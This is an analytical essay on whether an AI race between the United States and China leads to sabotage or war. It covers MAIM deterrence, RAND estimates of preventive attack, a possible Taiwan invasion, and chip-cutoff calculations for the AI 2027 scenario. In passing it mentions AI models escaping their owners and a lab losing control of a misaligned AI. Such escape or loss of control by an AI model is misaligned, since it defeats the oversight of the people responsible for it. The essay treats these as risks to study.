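In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name and much of its logic from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite MAIM at the point in AI 2027 where China considers war.

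MAIM rests on the claim that a rival's bid for superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. If it does, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example by locating every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building missile defenses good enough to prevent retaliation. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable such a project before it is finished. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

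The theory also assumes that AI projects are easy to attack and hard to defend, which other writers dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A government that understood this would expect to lose any project that frightened its rivals enough. This might lead to a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a treaty.

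Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read an AI developer's internal messages and get into its employees' devices and its buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Attackers steal model weights, secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. **Overt sabotage.** Attackers delete code, or launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants.
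4. **Kinetic attacks.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centers or their power plants.
5. **Broader hostilities.** A state attacks many data centers at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Theft and sabotage are at the same level here, but theft gives the attacker a model, while sabotage only sets the rival back. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks can do severe damage and leave few signs. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the victim may blame a failure on bad luck.

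*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several steps to keep the standoff stable. Each side should know how far the other is willing to go, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a larger war. States should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centers far from cities in case someone uses missiles anyway. Inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a project is breaking the rules, would let rivals leave ordinary AI services alone. States should also keep large numbers of chips away from rogue regimes and agree not to fortify their data centers, since even rumors of fortification could cause alarm. Such an agreement would follow the precedent of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

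The governments in AI 2027 meet few of these conditions. China hardens the CDZ by February 2027. The site is next to a nuclear power plant, so a missile strike on its electricity supply could do harm far beyond the loss of a data center. There are no inspections before the treaties at the end of each branch, and neither government announces which AI projects it would attack. China's threats in February 2028 are vague, and by then OpenBrain has already pulled ahead again. The two countries are vulnerable to each other in some ways, but they never establish the shared understanding that MAIM needs to work as a deterrent.

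Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against something close to what the President does in the slowdown ending. They discuss a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which would use the Defense Production Act to channel AI chips to a single site in the desert. They think this would alarm China, which would act rather than wait for America to dictate terms. In AI 2027, the President uses the same law in November 2027 to give OpenBrain half of the world's AI compute, though not at a single site, and China is considering war a month later. China is alarmed in the scenario, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but it responds differently than they predict.

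### How the case for racing becomes a case for attacking

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even if its supporters are right about superintelligence. Those supporters tend to assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. If these assumptions are true, China also understands the stakes and has reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence. The paper adopts the assumptions for the sake of argument and doesn't defend them.

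The argument relies partly on the claim that a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in capabilities. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, or see the outcome coming and intervene. This is close to Powell's point about the speed of a shift in power. A sudden jump would make the race worth winning, but it would also give the losing side the most reason to attack.

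Katzke and Futerman accept that an all-out nuclear war would threaten China as much as an American superintelligence would. A limited attack might look less dangerous, because both sides would want to keep it from becoming an all-out nuclear war. They suggest that a rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories. The rival would have to act before America finished its superintelligence, since afterward it might have no deterrent left.

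Proponents cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players don't suffer the consequences of the wars they start. AI 2027 also drew on such exercises, and nobody attacks a data center in its scenario.

According to Katzke and Futerman, America could avoid a serious risk of war in only three circumstances:

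- Its nuclear-armed rivals have not realized what superintelligence would mean.
- America can mislead them about how close it is.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race that an attack isn't worth the risk.

AI 2027 doesn't clearly fit any of these circumstances by August 2027. China's leaders take the race seriously, have learned the plans for Agent-4 from their spies, and can expect the gap to grow. The last comes closest, since Chinese doves still hope to steal another model.

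Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma. If America's rivals can steal its advances, they may keep up, and America gains little from the race. If they can't, they may turn to force. In AI 2027, China can still steal Agent-2 in February 2027, but in August it loses its last spy, and its hawks urge action against Taiwan. Better security protects OpenBrain from theft, but it also removes one of China's reasons not to use force.

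Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack. The three risks in their title are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They first give reasons to doubt that the race would lead to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. China and America both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless.

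However, Rendall and colleagues think leaders might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as America did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster.

In AI 2027, the *New York Times* reports on Agent-4 in October 2027, including signs that OpenBrain is losing control of its AI. By then at the latest, Beijing has both of the fears on which MAIM rests, that America will dominate China and that America will lose control of its AI. China responds by joining other countries in demanding a pause.

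Their October 2026 paper also describes dangers that don't depend on a deliberate decision to stop a rival's AI. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can't easily measure what an AI adds to military power. Both sides might therefore enter a war expecting to win, and one might not know the other had already hacked its systems. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to increase tensions over Taiwan, making a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

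This complicates any attempt to prevent war by sharing information. States in Powell's model fight even though they know each other's strength, because they can't trust each other's promises, whereas in these other cases they fight because they misjudge each other's strength. Inspections could prevent the misjudgment, but they could also confirm to the losing side that it is about to lose.

Finally, Rendall and colleagues criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that America should race ahead, spend part of its lead on safety, and then negotiate from a position of strength. They write that he seemed to assume that America could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. In the slowdown ending, America follows a similar plan and it works, although Safer-3's warning to the President mentions the risk of such a war.

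### The ladder in AI 2027

Matching the events of the scenario to the ladder from *Superintelligence Strategy* shows how each government escalates and where it stops:

| Level | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Has spies inside OpenBrain for years, until August 2027 | AI 2027 describes none, though officials know how far behind DeepCent is |
| Covert sabotage, including theft | Steals Agent-2 in February 2027; no sabotage described | May include some of the cyberattacks below, which AI 2027 doesn't describe in detail |
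| Overt sabotage | No successful attack described | Launches cyberattacks in February 2027 without serious immediate damage; by December 2027, in the slowdown ending, attacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about a quarter |
| Kinetic attacks | None; doves suggest entering a data center, but only to steal weights | Asks for a plan in August 2027; does not strike in October or later |
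| Broader hostilities | Repositions forces around Taiwan in February 2027; in the slowdown ending, considers war in December 2027 and makes vague threats by February 2028 | Repositions forces around Taiwan in February 2027 |

China goes almost straight from theft to talk of war, and the most surprising omission is covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders who tamper with weights or training data among the main threats to an AI project, and in early 2027 China has many spies inside OpenBrain. At first it has a good reason not to use them for sabotage, because it wants to steal a working model and may get only one chance. But this doesn't explain why one spy who stays in place for about six months after the theft only passes on secrets.

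China does interfere with OpenBrain in a way that isn't on the ladder. In AI 2027, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have been trying for years to turn the American public against AI, and they add to the backlash in October 2027. In the slowdown ending, public pressure is one of the reasons the committee votes to slow down. The bots may well do more to hold OpenBrain back than any cyberattack would have.

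China has the stronger motive to strike, but physical strikes would be a bigger step for China than for America. By August 2027 the CDZ holds about 60% of China's AI compute at one location, so America could do great damage by attacking a single site. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security tends to concentrate a project where one attack can reach it. OpenBrain's data centers are spread across the United States and linked by fiber-optic cables, and other American companies hold half of the world's compute, much of which the government could give to OpenBrain. China would probably have to attack many sites to wipe out America's lead, and attacks on that scale belong on the ladder's highest level.

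The United States escalates step by step, from cyberattacks to a plan for kinetic attacks. The idea of strikes returns in the October debate over Agent-4, while America is still ahead. Preventive war usually tempts the side that is falling behind, but America might fall behind if it stopped using Agent-4, and a strike on the CDZ could prevent that.

AI 2027 gives no reason for rejecting a strike beyond calling it extreme and unlikely. America's restraint is still easy to understand, because America has alternatives that don't require attacking a nuclear power. It can keep using Agent-4, or make up for a weaker model by taking over other companies' compute.

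China's restraint in the race ending is harder to explain. Its spies are gone and its treaty offer has been refused, so it has few peaceful options left. AI 2027 doesn't describe what the General Secretary considers doing next.

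## The case that the rivalry stays short of war

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project team that wrote AI 2027, explains why China loses the race. It doesn't explain why China accepts losing, which is the harder question once China's spies are gone and America has refused a treaty. Most of the arguments for expecting restraint come instead from research on preventive war, criticism of MAIM and studies of the losses an invasion of Taiwan would cause.

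### What the scenario's authors say

The team wrote the essay for readers who thought the scenario underestimated China. They estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and they expect little change through 2027. Export controls make computing power around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. In the scenario, China stays within three to six months of America only because it pools its chips. A single national project gets two-thirds of China's share, or 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15–20%.

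The team doubts that Chinese talent could close the gap. In its model, enlarging the research workforce a thousandfold with AIs as productive as the best human researchers would make progress only 25 times faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. By comparison, having two to four times as many good researchers as America would hardly help China.

None of this is a reason for China to leave Taiwan alone. The team places TSMC "within the US sphere of influence" because the company depends on equipment from America and its allies. That dependence helps Washington decide who may buy the chips, but it wouldn't stop a blockade or a missile. If compute decides the race and almost all the best chips come from one island, the island is an obvious target. One commenter on the essay was surprised not to see a scenario in which China invades in 2025 or 2026.

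A reader could still build a case for restraint out of the essay's material, although the team doesn't do so itself:

- **China might gain by waiting.** The team thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came that late.
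- **China learns from America in peacetime.** Algorithmic secrets leak through published papers, conversations with the models and researchers who change jobs. The team doesn't expect tighter security to stop this completely by 2027 or 2028, but a war might.
- **China needs TSMC too.** Huawei, China's biggest chip company, makes its best AI chips from TSMC wafers, and will depend on smuggled ones as controls tighten.

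These reasons are good in 2026 but much weaker by late 2027. Chinese chips that arrive in the 2030s won't help China if America has superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team's policy advice would weaken these reasons further. The team says it would most like an international agreement, but it advises people who care mainly about beating China to enforce the chip controls, which it thinks could preserve a strong American lead to 2035 and beyond. A Chinese leader who expected such a long American lead would have much less reason to wait.

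### How likely a preventive attack is

The most direct estimate comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place this estimate at the low extreme of the literature they cite and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

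Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and also believes that force is a cost-effective way to prevent this. They name four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in a newsletter about AI research. AI 2027 has something on each:

- **The expected shift in power.** By August 2027 officials in both countries fear that a lead of a few months could be decisive.
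- **How well an attack would work.** American cyberattacks slow DeepCent but never stop it.
- **What an attack would cost.** Both countries have nuclear weapons.
- **Whether conflict is coming anyway.** This includes the possibility that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. In the race ending, the General Secretary already fears regime change.

By the end of 2027, then, China's expectations about the balance of power and about American intentions both favor an attack. The losses it would suffer and doubt that an attack would work could still hold China back. Peace in the scenario depends heavily on these two factors, but AI 2027 doesn't show Chinese leaders weighing either.

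Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. If they are right, the danger would come more from the leading country than from the one behind it, the opposite of what most critics of AI 2027 expect. One possible explanation is that a country with AGI knows what it can do, whereas a country without it would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to go to war.

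AI 2027 fits this finding fairly well. While America is ahead, the White House asks for plans to bomb data centers in case its lead shrinks. But America doesn't have a monopoly for long, if at all, because DeepCent is only two or three months behind. By the time the Pentagon had destroyed the CDZ, China might already have a system as good as the one America wanted to keep to itself.

The low estimate also depends on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders in AI 2027 come to believe most of this during 2027, so the overall estimate may be too low for them. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become might make officials more willing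 to attack, but not telling them seems crazy.

The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because countries that are behind feel they have time to catch up. Governments can also lower the risk by making attacks harder. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also recommends a more resilient AI industry.

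This is nearly the reverse of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to agree not to fortify their data centers. A fully fortified data center might discourage an attack, but one still being fortified might invite it, since the rival could conclude that it will never have a better chance. In AI 2027, China follows only part of RAND's advice, because it hardens the CDZ but also concentrates its chips there.

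### Why MAIM might not describe what states do

One day before AI 2027 appeared, the researchers Wildeford and Delaney published a critique of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubted that governments would behave as the theory predicts. Some of their objections are reasons to expect peace, but others are reasons to expect dangerous confusion and don't support the restraint AI 2027 depicts.

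Superintelligence might not bring world domination, because capabilities may not jump suddenly, a country that is behind can steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces could probably survive an AI-enabled first strike. Even if it did, a government would attack to prevent this only if it realized in time that a rival was about to dominate it. Attacking would also break a strong norm, since everyone today regards training an AI as normal business and launching missiles at a data center as unacceptable.

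The risk of nuclear retaliation could also deter an attack. In a 2018 review of its nuclear policy, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so he doesn't find the threat of such strikes credible.

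The remaining objections concern stability. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answer this and other criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They reject much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence because MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than on punishing an attack afterward.

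| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Doubt raised by Wildeford and Delaney | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A rival can advance in small steps, none of which plainly justifies an attack | Fully autonomous AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can deter too |
| Visible threats | A state could hide its project, and outsiders may misjudge how powerful an AI is | Spies already have every reason to watch, and inspections could help |
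| Known attackers | An AI could imitate another country's hackers | The risk of sabotage discourages a project even if nobody can trace it |
| Surviving forces | Nobody knows whether a state could still hit back after an AI attack | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation |
| Reliable effects | The victim can rebuild, or move training elsewhere | Today's largest data centers are hard to bury and security is lax |
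| Weapons that stay under control | An advanced AI might escape its owners | This gives even allies a reason to worry about a project |
| Shared understanding | Few governments think in terms of MAIM | Norms adapt, and nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that some of these tests don't apply. A saboteur who wants to ruin a training run doesn't need a force that can survive a nuclear strike. But their answer on red lines works less well for AI 2027. They expect superintelligence to take months or years of fully autonomous research, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that it might take only days or weeks. In the race ending, only about two months separate Agent-4 from Agent-5, and by then China has no spies left to warn it.

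Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat of a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as evidence that vague red lines can work. They write that nobody seems eager to find out exactly where the line is, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But if a vague nuclear threat deters China from attacking the power grid, it could also deter China from attacking OpenBrain's data centers. The example supports Wildeford and Delaney's prediction of restraint at least as well as it supports MAIM.

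Mazarr worries most that a MAIM standoff would cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Each government would study the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity and have no obvious threshold for acting. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the threat may fail to deter, because a country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could then prevent the attack.

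Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. If two states are building superintelligence and can't see each other's progress, they will be tempted to strike early, with or without a theory of deterrence. The inspections, red lines and gradual escalation that MAIM recommends would at least give them options short of war. Even if a rival kept racing, it would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research.

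This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a policy, but Hendrycks and Khoja concede a lot to the pessimists. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate, and the states in AI 2027 hardly cooperate before the final treaties. They also mention a danger the scenario leaves out, which is that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leaders' models. A third nuclear power could therefore attack America and China even if both showed restraint.

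A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested counting theft as a form of sabotage, since it reduces the gap between the two sides. On that view, China sabotages OpenBrain's lead when it steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The theft is probably the best explanation of China's restraint early in the year, because it gives China most of what an attack could achieve at far lower risk. This explanation no longer holds once China can't steal the next model.

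Mazarr expects the problem to be milder because he thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. There would then be no single moment when either side could gain lasting dominance or the other would become desperate. He proposes that America and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI and make their societies more resilient. In his view, the Cold War did not become open war because both sides could retaliate after a first strike, and MAIM would replace that assurance with a constant threat of attack.

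AI 2027 disagrees with Mazarr about the speed of research but partly agrees with him about its effects. In the scenario, the new weapons take most of 2028 to build, so Chinese leaders may have more time to bargain than the pace of research suggests. But Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts. If leaders expected a sudden, decisive advantage, they might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

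### Why China might not invade Taiwan

An invasion of Taiwan would be a terrible gamble for China whatever happened in AI. Grazier, Siebens and Rawlins (2025), in *Rethinking the Threat*, a report for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, give four reasons:

- **Escalation.** A war over Taiwan could bring in the United States and turn nuclear.
- **Politics.** Most of China's youngest soldiers have no siblings, so heavy casualties would end many family lines. A defeat could ruin the Communist Party's legitimacy, and even a victory would leave it governing about 24 million embittered people.
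- **The economy.** China exported $3.41 trillion of goods in 2023, and a war would disrupt its shipping and invite sanctions. It also depends on imported food, especially soybeans.
- **The operation itself.** China would have to cross at least 80 miles of water in what might be the most complex military operation in history. The Allies used nearly 7,000 vessels to cross the English Channel in June 1944. Chinese troops would then have to fight through dense cities and an island that is mostly mountains.

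Grazier and colleagues consider the military argument the weakest of the four, because leaders who will accept enough losses can overcome most military obstacles. They think the other three are enough to make an invasion highly unlikely.

In AI 2027, the ranking might change. The political and economic arguments against war depend on peace being acceptable to Beijing. A General Secretary who expected an American superintelligence to remove him from power would have less to fear from sanctions and protests. The sea and the mountains would make an invasion as difficult as ever, and a long campaign is a poor way to win a race that may be over in months. But these obstacles protect Taiwan from conquest much more than they protect its chip exports, which China could interrupt without landing troops.

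In 2026 US intelligence agencies assessed that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. Most of AI 2027 takes place in that year, so the assessment is a good reason for the scenario to leave out a long-planned invasion. It is weaker evidence about what China would do in an AI crisis, since leaders who had no plan to invade might make one after learning about Agent-4. A judgment about invasion also does not rule out a blockade, a quarantine, the seizure of an outlying island or increased military pressure.

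In the Stimson report, Grazier and colleagues say that China's doctrine is to strongly prefer measures short of war, and that Beijing may see more coercion and limited military activity as less risky than an invasion, although these might fail too. The case against an invasion is therefore strong, but here too it doesn't extend to a quarantine, which AI 2027 never mentions. If anything, the risks of invading make a quarantine more attractive to a government that feels it has to act.

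### Whether the scenario makes too much of China

Another critic complained that AI 2027 focuses too much on the contest with China. In the critic's view, most of the story reads like a techno-thriller about an arms race, and readers learn to fear Chinese competition more than unsafe AI. The critic also found it suspicious that the Chinese AI is always misaligned while the American one has a chance of being safe, which makes humanity's safety and an American victory look like the same goal.

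The critic's main evidence was an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

A defender of the scenario replied that the critic had misread it. An American committee's vote on whether to slow down decides the ending, and America's choice to race leads to disaster. If every American AI company disappeared, DeepCent would probably build a misaligned AI itself. The outcome depends on whether the first superintelligence is aligned, wherever it comes from. The defender admitted not knowing how to rewrite the story to make this perfectly clear.

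The defender describes the plot accurately, but the critic has a point about its effect. A reader can finish AI 2027 believing that a lead of a few months decides who rules the world, and Burdette and Demelash say that sort of belief makes preventive attacks more likely. The scenario could therefore make leaders less restrained, even though it was written partly to warn against a race.

Rendall and colleagues write that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If AI 2027 exaggerates how much Chinese leaders care about the race, it also exaggerates their reasons to go to war over it, and the real China might be more restrained than the fictional one.

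### What restraint requires

Chinese leaders could hold back because they doubted that superintelligence would give America decisive power. Rendall and colleagues cite one such doubter, the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Influential people in China also seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence at all, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. But the same analysis predicts that China will follow American progress closely, so this skepticism might fade if something like Agent-4 arrived.

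Fear of escalation should last longer, because it doesn't depend on any theory of AI. In the slowdown ending, the President counts on it when he chooses to race. It protects much better against missile strikes than against covert sabotage or a quarantine, which a leader might expect to keep under control. It could also fail if America seemed close to being able to disarm China and Chinese leaders decided to act before they lost their nuclear deterrent.

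The remaining possibility is that China expects an acceptable deal. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. Today's promises may no longer constrain the United States once AI has made it far more powerful, which is Powell's commitment problem again. Its leaders may also be replaced, or may want different things once they have the power to get them. Public promises are therefore weak, since the reward for breaking them could be enormous.

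Patell and Guest still think reassurance could work, because a rival wouldn't need to be certain of its safety. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is about to get one, or that America would use it to destroy the Chinese state. It might also expect to catch up later. With that much uncertainty, a modest increase in trust could prevent an attack.

Stronger guarantees would make the betrayal itself difficult or impossible. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests investigating one approach, a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Another is reliable lie detection, which could show whether leaders meant to keep the treaties they signed. The treaty that ends the slowdown branch works similarly, because its special chips spare both countries from having to trust each other's good intentions for long.

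But that treaty comes in July 2028, after superintelligences have negotiated it. In 2027 human diplomats try for a deal several times and fail, usually because the side that is ahead sees no need for one. Patell and Guest argue that reassuring a rival is in a country's own interest, because a preventive war would do America great harm even if America won. During the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. In the race ending, the President has the same reason to accept the General Secretary's offer, but turns it down because America is winning.

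## What losing Taiwan's chips would do to the race

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop new AI chips from reaching the United States, but OpenBrain would keep the compute it already had. The damage would build up over the following months as expected shipments failed to arrive, so the loss would matter more the longer the race continued.

New chips matter so much because the industry is growing fast. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projects that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027, with factories making the other 60 million during the year. If production stopped at the start of 2027, the world would end the year with 40% of the compute it expected, even with every existing chip intact.

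America would lose little computing power to aging chips over a year or so. Companies replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), and in a stock that more than doubles every year, chips over three years old provide less than a tenth of the computing power. Chips tend to arrive at the end of a data center's construction, so a cutoff would leave America with finished buildings and no chips to put in them.

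### An early cutoff and a late one

The scenario's own figures illustrate the size of the loss. Dean expects the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, because chips get about 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories make about 1.65 times as much chip area. Growth so far has been close to this, at around 2.2-fold a year according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work. The total is a little behind Dean's projection of 18 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts it at just over 15 million in January 2026.

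Suppose that America's compute grows at this rate until it loses 80% of its new chips, roughly the share that Taiwan supplies in the scenario. After t years, its compute falls short of the trend by:

shortfall = 0.8 × (1 − 1/2.25ᵗ)

The term in parentheses is the fraction of the trend's compute that would have arrived since the cutoff. It starts at zero and approaches one, so the shortfall always stays below 80%.

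China would lose chips too. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China gains 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. About 450,000 of these are smuggled, 250,000 are legal imports and 800,000 come from Huawei. If a war stopped all smuggling and legal imports, China would lose about 47% of its new chips. The table compares a cutoff in mid-June 2026, when Party members are discussing a blockade, with one in mid-August 2027, when the hawks urge action because of TSMC.

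| | Cutoff in mid-June 2026 | Cutoff in mid-August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of comparison | Mid-August 2027 | Mid-November 2027 |
| Growth on trend since the cutoff | 2.58-fold | 1.22-fold |
| America's actual growth | 1.32-fold | 1.04-fold |
| American compute below trend | 49% | 15% |
| American lead without a cutoff | 7:1 | 7:1 |
| Lead if China loses smuggled and imported chips | 5:1 | 6.5:1 |
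| Lead if China loses nothing | 3.6:1 | 6:1 |

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The cutoff is immediate and complete, and it lasts.
- There are no stockpiles and no chips in transit.
- No installed chips wear out.
- Whatever supply remains keeps growing on trend, in both countries.
- The lead is the ratio of all American compute to all Chinese compute, which is 70% to 10% of the world total in August 2027.

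Stockpiles would matter most for the late cutoff. If America had two months' worth of chips in warehouses or on their way, the loss would hardly affect it before mid-October.

After the early cutoff, America would have about as much compute in August 2027 as it would otherwise have had in October 2026. This would be a serious setback, but America would still be far ahead of China. The President could also offset the loss by using the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain other companies' data centers, which would multiply its compute by 2.5. Even after a 49% loss, OpenBrain would then have about 28% more compute than it has in the scenario.

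But America can do this only once. This step leaves OpenBrain with five times DeepCent's compute in the slowdown ending, but would leave it with only 2.6 to 3.6 times as much after a cutoff of Taiwan's chips in June 2026.

The example may underestimate China's losses. Huawei's best AI chips depend on TSMC wafers, so a war could also stop much of what the example counts as domestic production. If China lost 80% of its new chips, as America does, the American lead would stay at 7:1 however early the attack came. If China lost all of them, the June 2026 cutoff would increase the lead to about 9:1. An attack narrows the gap only if China depends on Taiwan less than America does, and a Chinese leader would want to be sure of that before starting a war.

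### From lost chips to lost time

A lead in compute is not the same as a lead in research. One reader of AI 2027 wrote a short simulation to find out how an invasion would change the race itself, and whether the slowdown ending would still be possible. It starts from a simple rule. If C is a company's compute and k is how capable its AIs are, then capability grows at the rate:

dk/dt = √C × f(k)

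Here f(k) is how much AIs of capability k speed up research. Dividing both sides by f(k) and adding up over time shows that a company's progress depends only on its running total of √C, so the company with the larger total is ahead. The reader took the square root from AI 2027's estimate that about half of past AI progress came from more compute and about half from better algorithms. A second version replaces √C with C, on the grounds that once AIs do the research, the amount of research labor is proportional to the compute that runs them.

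The simulation uses these inputs:

- In May 2025, OpenBrain performs 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent 7.2 × 10²⁵, about a ninth as many.
- OpenBrain's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold.
- DeepCent's compute also jumps 2.5-fold in May 2026, when China pools its chips. OpenBrain gets a jump of the same size when China invades, because the government hands it its rivals' compute.
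- The invasion cuts the flow of new chips to OpenBrain by a factor of 18.
- DeepCent steals Agent-2 in January 2027, which raises its running total to match OpenBrain's.

In the square-root version, America keeps its lead despite the invasion if China never steals Agent-2. If China does steal it, an invasion in March 2026 shortens America's time in the lead to three months, which the reader thought made the slowdown ending impossible or highly unlikely. An invasion in November 2026 leaves eight months, but DeepCent might still overtake OpenBrain if OpenBrain slowed down for safety. In the second version, DeepCent catches up around mid-2028 after a March invasion and in late 2028 after a November one. If OpenBrain doesn't get the other companies' compute, DeepCent catches up in early 2028 after a November invasion.

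China did not invade on either date, so the simulation is now useful mainly for what it implies about timing. It also has a serious flaw, because the code cuts only OpenBrain's chip supply, even though the reader wrote that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year and, in the run with a March 2026 invasion, passes OpenBrain's around the middle of 2027. If DeepCent lost 47% of its new chips, as in the example above, it would pass OpenBrain about five months later.

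The theft is also too powerful. It erases OpenBrain's entire lead at once, whereas in AI 2027 DeepCent needs about a month just to get Agent-2 running efficiently. The square root is a guess, because even if compute was responsible for half of past progress, doubling a company's compute wouldn't necessarily make its research 1.4 times as fast.

Still, the two versions give a rough estimate of the delay caused by the missing chips in the earlier example. If research scales with the square root of compute, the June 2026 cutoff puts American research about two months behind schedule by mid-August 2027. If research is proportional to compute, the delay is about three months. China would fall one to two months behind its own schedule if it lost its smuggled and imported chips.

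America is only two months ahead at that point in the scenario, so an early cutoff could erase its lead if China escaped the damage, and might roughly halve it if China didn't. The late cutoff would do much less damage. By mid-November 2027 it would have set America back by three days to a week, and in the race ending OpenBrain is already using Agent-5 by then.

### How much America depends on Taiwan in 2026

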